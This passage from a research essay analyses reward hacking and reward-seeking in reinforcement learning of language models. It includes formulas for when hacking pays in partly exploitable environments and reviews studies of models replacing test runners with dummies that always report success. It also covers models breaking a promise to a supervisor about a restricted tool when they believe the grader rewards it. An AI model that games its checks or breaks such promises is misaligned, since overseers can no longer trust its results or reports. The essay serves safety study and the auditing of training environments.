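The evidence is strongest for latent methods with random errors, because moderate noise reduced accuracy only slightly in most of the models tested. Latent hacks with systematic errors also behave largely as predicted, as in the test-overwriting environment. Most exceptions involve hacks that models could produce on request but rarely tried in training, or flaws so varied that each hack worked on only a few problems.

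The evidence is indirect on how random reward errors affect training when the model lacks the needed method. Even accurate rewards did not improve two of Qu's string-editing models until worked examples enabled them to solve some problems. Noise should make matters worse. If the verifier randomly accepts 20 percent of wrong answers, about 97 percent of groups of 16 wrong answers will contain both passes and failures. An accurate verifier would reject all 16 and produce no update, but each mixed group pushes the model in a direction unrelated to the missing method. A direct test would add random errors to the rewards in a task like the artificial-language one, where the model had to build new steps before it could solve the hardest problems.

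Training on a task beyond the base model's abilities can also change behaviors that the reward ignores. Koller (2026) reports in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that unusual and seemingly nonsensical language appears in models' reasoning specifically when training cannot elicit the target behavior from the base model. He proves that RLVR, unlike supervised fine-tuning, places no limit on this drift. This is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning only selects among a model's existing ways of reasoning, although strange wording alone doesn't show that the reasoning is new.

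The results for absent hacks are mixed. When Lyu and colleagues planted no hacks, their small model learned none in 300 steps, even though the judges had exploitable flaws. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that larger models discovered hacks fairly easily without being told about them. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable programming environments, using a curriculum that encouraged exploration.

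One environment was designed so that no single hack would work on every task. GPT-OSS-120B nevertheless found one, by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The model may have been able to produce this trick occasionally from the start, or it may have assembled it from simpler tricks during training. Distinguishing these possibilities would require sampling the starting model many times on the same tasks.

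### When only some environments are exploitable

Real training mixes sound environments with flawed ones, so a hack that pays in one place may fail in another. Consider an illustration in which a share f of environments is exploitable. A hack earns 1 in those environments and 0 in the others, while honest work succeeds at rate s everywhere. The average rewards are

honest everywhere = s

hacking everywhere = f

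hacking only where it works = f + (1 − f) × s

Suppose a fraction f = 0.05 of environments are exploitable and honest work succeeds at a rate of s = 0.3. A model that works honestly everywhere gets an average reward of 0.30, and one that hacks everywhere gets only 0.05. A model that can recognize the exploitable environments and hacks only there gets 0.335. Its advantage over honest work is f × (1 − s), which is positive whenever some environments are exploitable and honest work sometimes fails.

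Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the model hacks in a share h of the exploitable environments and mistakenly hacks in a share m of the sound ones. Hacking pays overall if

h ÷ m > (1 − f) × s ÷ (f × (1 − s))

The right-hand side is about 8.1 in this example, so the model gains if it is more than about eight times as likely to hack in an exploitable environment as in a sound one. The table shows how this threshold changes with task difficulty when 5 percent of environments are exploitable.

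| Honest success rate | Reward for hacking everywhere | Reward for hacking only where it works | Minimum ratio of h to m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 28.5 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.335 | 8.1 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.098 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.2 |

On tasks that the model solves only 1 percent of the time, hacking earns more reward on average than trying to solve the task, even if the model can't tell the environments apart. This is consistent with the finding that hacks spread mainly on problems the model rarely solved.

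The number of flawed environments is therefore a poor measure of the risk. In the main example, halving their share from 5 to 2.5 percent raises the necessary ratio from about 8 to about 17. This makes hacking harder to learn, but hacking still increases reward for a model that can recognize the remaining flaws. Twenty environments with the same flaw and the same telltale sign may also be more dangerous than twenty with unrelated flaws, because every successful hack reinforces the same behavior. Developers auditing their environments would learn more by also recording which exploit works in each one, what identifies it and how often the model succeeds honestly.

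An audit of the verifier's mistakes can miss the problem. In the illustration, a model that always works honestly never triggers the flaw, so the verifier appears to make no errors. Once the model exploits the flaw wherever it can, 5 percent of its rollouts pass even though the model didn't do the task, and those rollouts account for 15 percent of its rewards.

These numbers are an illustration and assume that honest success stays constant, that hacks always work in flawed environments and that the model's tendency to hack can differ freely between environments. But real models often carry habits across tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a model trained partly on tasks that required follow-up questions began to ask unnecessary ones in ordinary conversations, and its developers added penalties to reduce them. A hack could spread to sound environments in the same way, but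 it would lose reward there and training would discourage it.

### Why varied training might favor a general strategy

A model could recognize exploitable environments by learning a separate sign of each flaw, or by predicting in every environment what the check will reward. The second strategy may be harder to learn in any one environment, but it works in many.

Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that Apollo Research published in December 2026 with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to measure and compare explanations that had mostly been qualitative. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

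Variety in the training environments could matter because it limits how much practice a narrow trick gets. If a run spreads a million rollouts evenly over 1,000 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets at most 1,000 rollouts of practice, while a strategy that carries over perfectly between environments can benefit from all one million. With ten environments, each narrow trick could get up to 100,000 rollouts, so the general strategy would have less of an advantage.

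*Physics of RL* develops this reasoning in a toy model, in which each rollout either reasons about what earns reward or uses a method specific to the environment. Three quantities determine which kind takes over:

- the skill gap, which is how much more often reward-seeking rollouts succeed at the start;
- learnability, which is how quickly each approach improves with practice;
- transfer, which is how much a change in one environment carries over to others.

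In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a higher success rate than the local method and the local method doesn't improve too quickly. It can also win from an equal success rate if it improves much faster. Adding environments increases the effect of transfer. If reward-seeking starts with a higher success rate and transfers at least as well as the local methods, it can dominate given enough environments, even if it is very rare at first. The number of environments required grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity.

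The model assumes that practice at the local method doesn't help reward-seeking rollouts, or vice versa, which its author considers unrealistic. It also leaves out the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. One reader objected that if a language model must first learn to solve each task anyway, it may gain little by also thinking about the grader. The argument predicts that variety favors general strategies, but not reward-seeking in particular. Arithmetic, careful checking and a sincere effort to follow instructions also work across many environments, and which strategy wins depends on which earns the most reward.

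### Do models learn to follow the grader?

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines reward-seeking as actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the conclusion. A simple game-playing program can exploit its score without any concept of reward, and a reward-seeking model may decide not to cheat because it expects the grader to notice.

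Behavior alone often can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that seeks its grader's approval acts just like one that tries to help its user whenever both goals lead to the same action. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these two goals by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one option and the developer prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in how often the two copies choose an option shows how strongly the model follows the grader.

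The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capability, without safety training. The documents first concerned trivial programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and developers. In a control where the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed little during training, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better.

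In an honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These results come from one training run, and the honesty test compares only two of its checkpoints, but they are good evidence that the later model's honesty depended more than the earlier one's on what it believed the grader wanted. They don't show why it followed the grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that people often interpreted late o3 as simply wanting reward on the current task. But Højmark and colleagues' measure would give the same result for a model that sought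 approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification.

In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by the pseudonymous author vigji (2026), repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not replicate. The two models had different training, so this doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it shows that RLVR doesn't always make a model more sensitive to its grader.

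Training that rewards hacks may have a stronger effect. On one style choice, the difference in the grader's favor was 33 points for the unmodified GPT-OSS-120B and 86 points for a version trained to hack. The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training shifted much less.

Yudelson and Ivanov found less general behavior when they trained the same two starting models on their exploitable environments. Both models hacked more often in new programming environments, and sometimes in other settings too. But they often stopped after trying the first exploit they thought of. In a maze task, they rarely looked for the file that defined the reward, though they exploited it successfully when they did.

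Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of specific hacks and a slight preference for using them, not a general drive to seek reward. This counts against a simple version of the diversity prediction, since the training included many kinds of hack. However, nearly all the environments involved software engineering, and Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that longer or more varied training might have produced a more general tendency.

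### Was the tendency selected or newly formed?

The o3 results fit the idea that training amplified an existing tendency. The early checkpoint already broke its promise 16 points more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. GPT-OSS-120B also favored the grader by 33 points before anyone trained it to hack. But both models had been through some reinforcement learning by then, so neither result shows that the tendency came from pretraining.

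Finding no measurable preference for the grader in a checkpoint would also be inconclusive. If a model reasoned about its grader in one response in 1,000, this could change its measured behavior by at most 0.1 percentage points. The honesty test used about 300 samples per condition, so its margin of error is several percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a rare tendency from none.

A general tendency could also form from narrower habits. A model might learn to look for test files in one environment and to guess a judge's preferences in another, until updates to shared parameters merge these habits into general reasoning about what earns reward. An earlier case study offers some support, since the model it tracked learned to predict the verifier's decisions before it began to reason about exploiting them. To show that the general tendency was new, researchers would have to sample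 the starting model heavily on the training prompts and find the narrow habits without the general reasoning. OpenAI has not released o3's base model. Olmo 3 would be better suited to the test because its checkpoints are public, but the tendency did not grow in that model.

### Which parts depend on the sharpening view?

The explanation of how errors affect training does not depend on where behaviors come from. Random errors preserve the order of the reward gaps whether the model acquired a correct method in pretraining or during reinforcement learning, and a flaw favors a hack equally in both cases. The calculations for mixed environments also hold in both cases. The Price equation assumes only that any output possible after an update was possible before it, which is true of language models on either view.

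The sharpening view bears on whether the base model determines which behaviors are available. If it does, developers could identify most potential hacks by sampling the starting model as heavily as the training run will. If reinforcement learning also builds new behaviors, a list of hacks made before training will go out of date. A hack that combines several familiar steps could develop long after the run begins, as the combined steps did in the artificial-language experiment, so developers would have to keep sampling during training.

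Models with the same starting performance can also differ in ways that affect later learning. Beam's developers rewrote the reasoning in some of their supervised training data to be more concise. This didn't change the model's initial score for conversation quality, but the score then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning.

The two views also differ in how much noise training should tolerate. Under GRPO, noise slows the growth of rare behaviors more than that of common ones, and a new behavior starts out very rare. So if reinforcement learning teaches new behaviors, training should tolerate less noise on tasks that require them than on the familiar mathematics problems where researchers have mostly measured noise tolerance.
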